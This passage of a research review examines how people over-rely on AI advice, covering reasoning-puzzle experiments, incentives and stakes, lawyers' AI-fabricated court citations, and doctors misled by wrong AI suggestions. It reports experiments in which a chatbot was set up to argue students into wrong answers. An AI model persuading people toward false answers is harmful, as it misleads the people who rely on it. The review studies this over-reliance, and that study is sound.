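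It is less clear that payment and feedback made people check the chatbot more carefully. They raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one item without a chatbot. Accuracy rose less on items with a wrong chatbot, from 30.7% to 45.5%. People became better at the puzzles themselves, and someone who has worked out that the answer is 15 has no reason to accept 20 from the chatbot. Money may have made them try harder, and feedback may have taught them that the puzzles contain a catch. Participants working at home for a bonus also had a reason to look up answers elsewhere, though the instructions forbade it.

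One group got both payment and feedback and the other got neither, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered. Jones and colleagues tested feedback without payment for correct answers. They randomly chose which students would see the right answer after each conversation. Each student first had four conversations with a chatbot that was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, the chatbot argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

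| Chatbot's record over four conversations | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |
| Always right | 38% | 67% |

When the chatbot had a bad record, feedback made students less than half as likely to accept a wrong answer. When it had a good record, students who had received feedback were more likely to accept its first error. Feedback taught them how reliable the chatbot had been, which protected them only when its record was a good guide to its next answer. As with the flight simulator's constantly reliable automation, a good record left people poorly prepared to catch an occasional failure.

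Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, and the evidence on whether feedback helps people using such a chatbot is mixed. On the final question, a chatbot that had been right half the time persuaded 80% of students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, which gave feedback, and 88% in their second, which did not. The difference is small and comes from separate experiments and from questions on which the students were unsure. On earlier questions that students had answered confidently, the same kind of chatbot's success rate at persuading them fell from 77% to 54% as feedback accumulated. Feedback alone could perhaps explain some of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third study, but these figures don't show how much.

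Shaw and Nave stress that people kept following wrong answers even when they were paid and given feedback. But their participants had little chance to learn. Each person saw six items with the chatbot, which was wrong on about three. Someone who consulted it on half the items would have seen one or two of its errors.

### Who follows wrong answers

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks and enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute, 13-item test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

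In the first study, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.47, which would raise a 50% chance to about 78%. Each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence multiplied the odds by 0.23, which would lower a 50% chance to about 19%. People with a higher need for cognition did better on items where the chatbot was wrong, and in this study that seems to be mostly because they opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably less likely to follow its wrong answers.

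Trust was the most consistent of the three predictors, and in the second study it was the only one that predicted whether people followed the chatbot. In the pooled data, all three traits distinguished people who followed wrong answers from people who corrected them. Jones and colleagues also found that students with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade, but a one-standard-deviation difference in that trait corresponded to only about four percentage points.

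These are correlations, and the one for trust is weaker evidence because participants rated their trust after using the chatbot. People who had just relied on it may have reported more trust as a result. The intelligence test is a lot like the puzzles, so people who did well on it may have been able to solve the puzzles themselves and compare their answers with the chatbot's. Differences in effort could produce the same pattern, because someone hurrying through the study may both copy the chatbot and do badly on a timed test.

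### Confidence and self-assessment

In Shaw and Nave's first study, average confidence was 77.0% with AI access and 65.3% without it. The chatbot was right on about half the items, so people with access averaged about 51% correct, compared with 45.8% for those without. Confidence therefore rose about twice as much as accuracy. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot.

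In the third study, participants rated their confidence after every item, before any feedback. They were more confident on items with AI access than on the item without it (82.2% against 77.5%). Ten more points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer. But participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so their ratings gave almost no warning of its mistakes.

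Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per problem, and afterwards they estimated how many answers they had got right. They scored three points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but lower than ChatGPT working alone, and they overestimated their own scores by four points. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, puts the average estimate at about 17 out of 20 and the average score at about 13.

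A second study with 452 people added a group without AI and a bonus for correctly estimating one's own score. The overestimation persisted. This makes it less likely that people misjudged their scores because they had no reason to think about them, but the bonus did not directly reward checking ChatGPT's answers.

People also overestimate themselves without AI, so ChatGPT isn't responsible for the whole four-point gap. Its clearest effect was that strong and weak performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. In the group without AI, the weakest performers overestimated the most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests the pattern changes with AI because output normally reflects a person's competence, but a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. People then can't tell much about how well they understood the problem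 from how good their work looks.

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The chat logs point to a possible reason for the poor self-assessment. According to Dolan, most participants pasted the question into ChatGPT and accepted the output without much challenge. They had not worked on the problem long enough to find out whether it was difficult. Participants had to use ChatGPT on every problem, which may have encouraged this.

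If people feel equally sure of an AI's right and wrong answers, checking only when they feel unsure won't direct their checks to the wrong ones. This may be a problem for programmers too. People may also sometimes suspect an error but not act on it. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback rated an always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than an always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they were equally likely to be persuaded by either.

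### Surrender, offloading or a reasonable bet

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3, which people can use in two ways. In cognitive offloading, a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps reasoning, as when using a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer instead of using their own judgement.

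The distinction between surrender and offloading is sensible, but the experiments measured it by people's answers. When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and correcting it as offloading. Someone who worked through the faulty explanation and found it convincing would therefore count as having surrendered, while someone who glanced at the chatbot, ignored it and solved the puzzle alone would count as having offloaded, despite delegating nothing. When the chatbot was right, a careful person and a careless one would give the same answer. Evidence that people had stopped thinking would have to come from how they reached their answers, such as whether they tried the puzzle before opening the chat or how long they spent on the explanation.

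Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* reprints results in which GPT-4 answered 96% of such items correctly, compared with 38% for people. Participants who knew chatbots from ordinary use had good reason to expect a right answer, and in the first two studies mistakes carried no penalty. Their high confidence is also consistent with this, since people who believe a source is nearly always right should feel surer of an answer it supports.

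The bet would have raised scores slightly even with the experimenters' faulty chatbot, since following the chatbot on every item would have produced about 50% correct answers, compared with the 45.8% that people managed alone. In the third study, however, people with payment and feedback scored 63.3% on items with the chatbot and 64.2% on items without it. They were solving most of the puzzles themselves, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not help them on average. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy, so their data are compatible with both descriptions. But checking an answer would have taken little effort, which is evidence against a purely sensible bet.

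The design also makes the catch rate of about 20% hard to apply elsewhere. A chatbot that is wrong half the time should put people on their guard, if they find out. But its errors were the ones people tend to make themselves, and a random wrong answer such as 47 medals would presumably have fooled far fewer people. There are also older doubts about the test, and *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) reviews them, including doubt that the test captures the moment when someone overrides a first impression. Shaw and Nave call for experiments with other kinds of reasoning and with repeated use over time.

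*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* is a preprint with no public reviews listed on Sciety, a site that collects them. Experiments by Jones and colleagues support its finding that people often accept wrong answers from a chatbot, but these are not a replication because they used different questions and a chatbot told to persuade people. A replication that asked people for their own answers first, and paid one group and gave feedback to another, would remove the two largest ambiguities in the results.

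## Whether higher stakes make people check more

The cost-benefit account predicts that people miss fewer AI errors when the stakes are high, at least if they bear the loss themselves. People often claim the opposite, arguing that pressure makes users hurry or defer to the machine. Shaw and Nave's third study seems to support the account, but the same participants received both payment and immediate feedback, so the improvement may not have come from the payment.

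Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model how much stakes should matter. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or does the task alone. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and doing the task takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting pays at least as well when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

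Suppose the effort of answering a question without AI is worth 2 cents, a right answer earns 6 cents and a wrong one loses nothing. A sensible person would then accept answers from an AI that is up to 33 percentage points less accurate than they are. If a right answer instead earns 60 cents and a wrong one loses 60 cents, they would accept a gap of less than 2 points.

Higher stakes therefore make people less tempted to save effort by accepting a worse answer. But they give people no reason to override an AI they believe is more accurate than they are, and they don't correct that belief if it is wrong. The model leaves out quick checks that take less effort than redoing the task. Higher stakes should encourage these checks whether the person or the AI is more accurate.

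### The "I don't know" experiments

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of payment without feedback. In five studies, the researchers asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

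In Study 1a (314 people), one group had no AI, and the other could send any question to a live model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b (310 people) replaced it with recorded wrong answers, which participants could still request. Neither study paid participants for accuracy.

Studies 2, 3 and 4 each had four groups, with or without AI and with or without money at stake. The paid groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Study 2 (812 people) explained this rule once and had participants rate their confidence after each question. Study 3 (843 people) dropped the confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing, and repeated the payment rule beside every question. Study 4 (853 people) was the same as Study 3 except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

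| Study | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
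| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

AI access nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. It also lowered the share of correct answers, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Money helped people with AI access avoid the AI's errors. Study 4 gives the clearest evidence because everyone in its AI groups saw the wrong answers. About 8% of responses were correct or "I don't know" without money, compared with about 21% with it. These figures are a rough minimum for how often people caught the errors, since others may have rejected the AI's answer and guessed wrong. They are inexact partly because the scoring was lenient. On a question about what vehicle a character drives, the AI answered a Fiat 500 and the scorers accepted "a car", so someone who followed the AI but answered vaguely could score a point.

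In Studies 2 and 3, money also made people ask for the AI's answer less often. The average fell from 5.44 to 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. This is a little odd, because asking was free and people could ignore the answer. Perhaps some already doubted the AI, or searched the web instead. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked elsewhere. But in Studies 3 and 4, money did not raise accuracy among people without AI, who had just as much reason to search, so searching probably wasn't the main cause.

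### Why money did not bring back "I don't know"

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, average confidence in the paid groups was 73.5% with AI and 37.7% without it. Most people with AI access therefore saw no financial reason to say "I don't know". Money can make people more careful when they doubt their answers, but these people rarely did.

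In Study 2, participants who used AI with money at stake got about 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions, while answering "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing. People without AI also answered more often than was sensible under the rule and lost about 8 cents on average, so some of the reluctance to admit ignorance has nothing to do with AI.

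Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly, so trusting the AI was not unreasonable, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles. People also have less reason to say "I don't know" when a source they trust has given them an answer. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested an AI that is usually right. Another good test would be to tell some participants the AI's true accuracy, since following it would then be harder to justify.

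### What the missing interaction means

Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would lead to more "I don't know" answers, but less so for people with AI. The effect of money on these answers did not differ significantly between people with and without AI in Study 2 (p = 0.31), Study 3 (p = 0.51) or Study 4 (p = 0.78).

In Study 3, paying people raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it. AI access lowered that share by 30 points among unpaid people and by 33 points among paid people. Payment therefore still affected answers when people had AI, and the results don't support the idea that higher stakes make people much more deferential to it.

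But a non-significant interaction doesn't show that money had the same effect with and without AI. Averaging the three studies, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an interaction of about −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +2. The effect of money without AI was only about 6 points, so AI could have weakened it considerably without these studies detecting the change.

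The result also depends on the scale. The rise from 2% to 8% among people with AI is fourfold, while the rise from 32% to 41% among people without it is only a little over a quarter. In relative terms, money had a larger effect on people with AI, the reverse of the prediction. The researchers analyzed percentage points, so their finding of "no interaction" does not establish a general fact about how people respond to stakes.

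For accuracy, there was a significant interaction between money and having AI in Studies 3 and 4. Money made people who had AI more accurate and made almost no difference to people who didn't. One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but the paper's numbers clearly show this pattern. The pattern makes sense if money led people to question the AI's answers without giving them any new knowledge of films.

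### Experiments where higher stakes did not help

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, separated a financial penalty from a time limit. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's opinion and then judged again. Each person did eight reviews under each of three payment rules, and the AI was wrong on half of them:

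- 50 cents for each correct answer.
- The same bonus, but a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- The same bonus, but only for correct answers within 30 seconds.

The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the AI's opinion. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. With the penalty, people who saw no explanation of the AI's opinion stuck with a correct first answer against wrong advice 6% less often. Those who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT did so 8% less often. The rate did not change among those who saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted in the review.

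People's accuracy at identifying fake reviews in this collection is usually only 55%, barely better than guessing. Someone who doesn't know what a fake review looks like can spend longer reading one and still not recognize it. In the cost-benefit rule, the penalty raised L, but q, the chance that a check succeeds, stayed low. This result is weak evidence about people who know how to check, such as an accountant reviewing an AI's arithmetic.

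A smaller experiment more directly supports the claim that higher stakes do harm. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease from images of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI. The low-stakes group expected a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group expected £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. With the AI, the high-stakes group took longer, was no more accurate overall and gave more wrong diagnoses when the AI was wrong.

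Johnson changed the money and the story together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The accuracy needed to keep the full bonus also differed, at 75% for the low-stakes group and 90% for the high-stakes group. A difficult target may itself make people defer to an AI, whatever the size of the bonus. The high-stakes group also may not have felt that more was at stake, since both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5.

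In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that a person would stick with a correct diagnosis against wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09). The interaction with high stakes has an odds ratio of 0.32, and multiplying the two gives about 1, so by the model's estimate, taking longer neither helped nor hurt under high stakes. The claim in the abstract is stronger: that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

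### Paying for independent work

Holstein and colleagues kept the maximum pay the same and changed what people had to do to earn it. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to classify the image themselves when the AI had low confidence.

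People accepted the AI's answer without trying the task on 51% of images in the first group, 13% in the second and 20% in the third. Accuracy barely differed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. In the second group, people often chose to classify an image but then submitted the AI's answer anyway, so they earned the bonus without improving the result.

The third group did better on the images where people tend to outperform the AI (57.3%, compared with 49.9% in the first group). The researchers report both this gain and the small overall gain in accuracy as highly significant, but their tests seem to greatly overstate the certainty. For overall accuracy, they report a standardized difference of 0.09 and a t value of 5.04, but with 60 people per group, a difference that small would ordinarily give a t of about 0.5. The fall in reliance is large enough to be significant despite this problem, but the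 gains in accuracy may not be real.

People who are paid to override an AI may override it more often without catching more errors. Paying them for correct final answers avoids that problem, but someone must then find out which answers were correct.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings seem to offer evidence that high stakes don't make people check. A lawyer who cites a case that an AI made up risks a fine and damage to the client's case, and looking up a citation is usually quick. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It had 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

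In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. The judges found that she had used AI to write much or all of a brief, had not checked it and had not been forthcoming when they asked. Legal Newsline reports that she first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to clean up her prose.

In September 2025, a California appeals court fined another lawyer $10,000 over quotations that chatbots had fabricated. He told the court he hadn't checked the quotations because he didn't know that generative AI often invents legal sources, according to beSpacific's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. In South Korea, a lawyer admitted searching with Google's Gemini and not properly checking the results, Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this* reports. The lawyers in the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*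 (2023), said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

If the California lawyer was telling the truth, his behavior fits the cost-benefit account, because someone who thinks p is zero has no reason to check, however large the loss. The lawyers in *Mata* were describing a high c. But people give these explanations to judges who are deciding how to punish them, so they have an incentive to claim ignorance rather than admit carelessness. The changing story in *Fletcher* is a good reason not to treat such explanations as reliable evidence of why people failed to check.

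The database can't show that high stakes lower the catch rate, because it records only failures. Suppose AI tools put invented citations into 100,000 draft filings, and lawyers catch the problem in 98% of them. The other 2,000 filings could end up in the database. Suppose also that people writing casual emails catch only 20% of the errors in their drafts. Nobody records the errors they miss, so the lawyers would look worse even though they caught a much larger share. These numbers are made up, and lawyers may actually catch a smaller share than email writers do. To find out, researchers would need the drafts that lawyers corrected before filing and a comparison with similar, lower-stakes work.

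Courts are also unusually good at exposing false citations, because opposing lawyers and judges have reason to look them up. A false reference in an internal memo may go unnoticed for years.

Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. People who represent themselves may have a lot to lose, but checking is harder for them because they often lack legal training and access to research databases.

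Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline, but more checking by lawyers could have the same effect, and some of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Adding the 2026 quarterly figures, including 117 for the unfinished fourth quarter, gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total. Charlotin presumably found many of the missing cases later, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

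### Taking "high stakes" apart

A lawyer who misses an error in an important brief due tomorrow could lose money, harm a client and have to explain the mistake to a judge. The lawyer may also be anxious, short of time and working on difficult law. Any of these could affect how much the lawyer checks, and experiments have separated the effects of only some of them.

| Part of "high stakes" | Has anyone varied it alone? | Finding |
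|---|---|---|
| Larger gain or loss for the user | Yes, with AI advice | Fewer AI errors followed in Marcoccia and colleagues; little change in accuracy in Haduong and Smith |
| Loss to someone else | Not in these experiments; Johnson also changed the bonus and target | More wrong advice followed |
| Accountability | Yes, with older automation | Fewer commission errors |
| Deadline | Yes, with AI advice | Lower accuracy |
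| Stress | Not separately from money or deadlines | Unknown |
| Harder material | Not separately in these experiments | Unknown |

Accountability means having to answer to someone for a decision, and it can matter even when no money is involved. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance on an automated aid. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 study of business managers by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz in which pressure from responsibility instead led to less appropriate reliance on AI. The managers in that study reported what they would do, and their actual behavior was not observed.

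These findings may be compatible if people respond to what others will blame them for. A manager who expects more criticism for wrongly overruling an AI than for wrongly following it has a personal reason to follow it. Someone who must justify each answer has a reason to check. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that a reviewer will examine every wrong answer, and others that the reviewer will examine only the cases where they overruled the AI. Both groups would need the same pay and AI advice.

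The evidence on deadlines is stronger. Haduong and Smith found that the 30-second limit lowered accuracy, as Shaw and Nave's time limit had. Yet people under the limit used only about 20 seconds on average, so most weren't running out of time. Haduong and Smith attribute the rushing to anxiety, and one participant described simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews. Stress is a plausible explanation, but a visible countdown might make people hurry even if they feel calm. To separate the two, a study would have to raise stress without a clock and measure that stress.

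*Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes research by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which people said they relied more on AI when they were short of time or knew little about the subject. Important work is often urgent and difficult, so someone comparing it with routine work could easily blame the stakes for errors that came from haste or lack of knowledge. A fair test would give people the same material and time, and change only what they stood to lose.

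## Doctors given wrong advice

In experiments, more experienced doctors follow bad advice less often, but how much less depends heavily on the task. Doctors should be better placed to catch an AI's errors than people judging hotel reviews, who gained little from a penalty for mistakes because hardly anyone can recognize a fake review. Doctors have spent years learning what a correct answer looks like, and a patient may suffer if they accept a wrong one.

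### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The best-known experiment is the one with test mammograms mentioned earlier, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The category guides what happens next, such as routine screening or a biopsy, but isn't a diagnosis. Each time, the radiologists saw a suggested category on the screen that they believed came from an AI, but the AI was simulated.

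The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The figures for their experience in mammography come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Right category, correct suggestion | Right category, wrong suggestion |
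|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists got five or six right on average, and the inexperienced got two or three.

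The very experienced group had nearly all of the advantage. The 5-percentage-point gap between the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups could be chance, given how much individuals varied. The 21-point gap between the moderately and very experienced groups is hard to explain by chance, although the very experienced group had only five people.

The same figures give a rough estimate of d', a measure of how well each group told wrong suggestions from correct ones. Anyone who chose the wrong category after a correct suggestion must have rejected that suggestion. The inexperienced group therefore rejected about 20% of correct suggestions and corrected about 20% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of about zero, compared with about 0.8 for the very experienced group. These are minimum values, because some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category.

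The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% may combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. The study can't separate the two because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, no group read the mammograms without AI. If beginners would have got half of them right unaided, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. Other research suggests that at least part of the fall is real harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

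In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. "Automation bias" may partly be an ordinary readiness to take advice when unsure, whatever its source.

### The opening run of correct suggestions

The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would be credible. Unlike a hospital's AI, which normally comes with some reputation, an unfamiliar program in an experiment has none, so radiologists who saw an obvious mistake on the second mammogram might have ignored its suggestions from then on.

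The inexperienced radiologists found the system credible. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten, although it was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms. But every radiologist saw the opening run of correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much that run contributed to the result. A second group that saw wrong suggestions from the start would have settled this.

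Radiologists also sped up during the session, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). That could be a sign of growing trust, but people also get faster at new tasks with practice.

### When the AI stays silent

The simulated AI always made a suggestion, but screening software can also fail to mark a cancer, which can lead readers to miss it too (an omission error). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations, both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

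The same readers also worked without AI, so this study has the baseline that the mammogram experiment lacked. The difference of 32 points is close to the 29 points that Lyell and colleagues found when prescribing software wrongly raised no alert. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers fixated on the missed cancers less often and for less time. This fits the attention account from the flight-simulator experiments. It also suggests one limit of expertise, since knowing what a tumor looks like helps little if a reader barely glances at it. However, the study was small, and its organizers deliberately included many AI errors.

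### Language-model advice with planted errors

A chatbot's diagnosis comes with reasons that a doctor can check. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test whether physicians catch errors in such advice from ChatGPT-4o. The resulting paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examines whether doctors who know about AI's weaknesses and are free to ignore its advice are still vulnerable to its errors.

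The trial randomized 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases, with the option of consulting the model's advice. The researchers left the advice unaltered for one group and planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases for the other. The physicians with access to the flawed advice reasoned less accurately.

Both groups had the same cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But one group got flawed advice and the other got mostly good advice, and no group worked without access to the model. Some of the difference may therefore come from good advice that the group given flawed advice didn't get. On the other hand, physicians who chose not to consult the model never saw the planted errors, so the average effect is smaller than the effect on those who read them.

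The course did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial included none. The trial also provides little evidence about clinical experience. A course on AI can teach a doctor that chatbots make things up, but recognizing that a diagnosis doesn't fit a patient takes medical knowledge.

### Residents and misleading risk estimates

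Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training level more directly in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They recruited 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

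Each resident read 15 invented cases: five benign, five intermediate and five malignant. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written them, and two radiologists had checked and edited them. The cases described the findings in words, with no images. Each included an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a statement interpreting it. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading one, and the two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents saw only one version of each case, and about half of the estimates were misleading. For each case, they chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

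| Residents | Right next step, sensible estimate | Right next step, misleading estimate | Right category, sensible estimate | Right category, misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 88.0% | 85.3% |

Misleading estimates made almost no difference to the advanced residents. Early-stage residents did worst on malignant cases, where a falsely low estimate cut the share of correct next steps from 92% to 48%. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for early-stage ones (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30).

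An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. The 300 answers came from only 20 people, and the figures for malignant cases are based on 25 answers per condition in each group. Residents also can't be randomly assigned to a year of training. Those in the later years were older, had finished the breast rotation and had presumably seen more patients, and any of these could have caused the difference.

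There was again no group without AI, which would have helped in interpreting the early-stage residents' results. Even with a sensible estimate, they put only 44% of malignant cases in the right category, though they chose the right next step for 92% of them. They seem to have known too little to classify these cases and may have chosen the next step largely by following the AI. If so, both their 92% and their 48% were largely the result of relying on it.

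### A copilot with errors of its own

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a working product that made its own mistakes, unlike the experiments in which researchers planted errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by a version of GPT-4o. The copilot generated possible diagnoses during all 260 consultations, but doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random.

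The hidden suggestions show how often a doctor would have made the same mistake as the AI anyway. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the copilot's main suggestion. The published figures give the number of wrong suggestions, and the second row assumes all the others were right.

| Copilot's main suggestion | Matched when hidden | Matched when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
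| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

Doctors who saw the copilot's wrong suggestions made the same errors 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who couldn't see them. The second group presumably made those errors because an unusual illness misleads people and software in similar ways, so only the difference of about 17 points could be due to seeing the suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −3 to +37 points (p = 0.09), so the trial doesn't establish either that the copilot caused over-reliance or that it was safe.

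Showing doctors a right suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 18 points, almost exactly as much as showing a wrong one. Seeing the suggestions apparently made doctors more willing to agree with the copilot but no better at telling when it was wrong. In signal-detection terms, d' hardly changed (0.6 with suggestions hidden, 0.7 with them shown), while the criterion rose from about 0.1 to 0.5. Greater agreement can still improve results when the AI is right more often than not, as it was here. The share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct rose from 62% to 75%.

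Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the copilot raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Doctors who did worst without it gained 35 points, while those who did best showed no clear change. One possible explanation is that skilled doctors have less to gain from advice and just as much to lose. But the researchers ranked doctors and cases by the same unassisted results they used as the baseline, so a doctor who was unlucky without the copilot would look weak and then seem to improve with it. The researchers treat these results as exploratory, and they did not test the effect of years of experience. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot, though the data and code are public.

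### What experience adds

To overrule an AI's suggestion, a doctor needs enough knowledge to reach their own answer and enough confidence to prefer it when the two conflict.

The residents' ratings show that knowledge helps people spot AI errors. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in each risk estimate from one to five. Advanced residents gave sensible estimates a median of 5 and misleading ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. The advanced residents could work out from the cases which estimates were wrong. A beginner using the same AI may keep trusting it because they don't recognize its mistakes.

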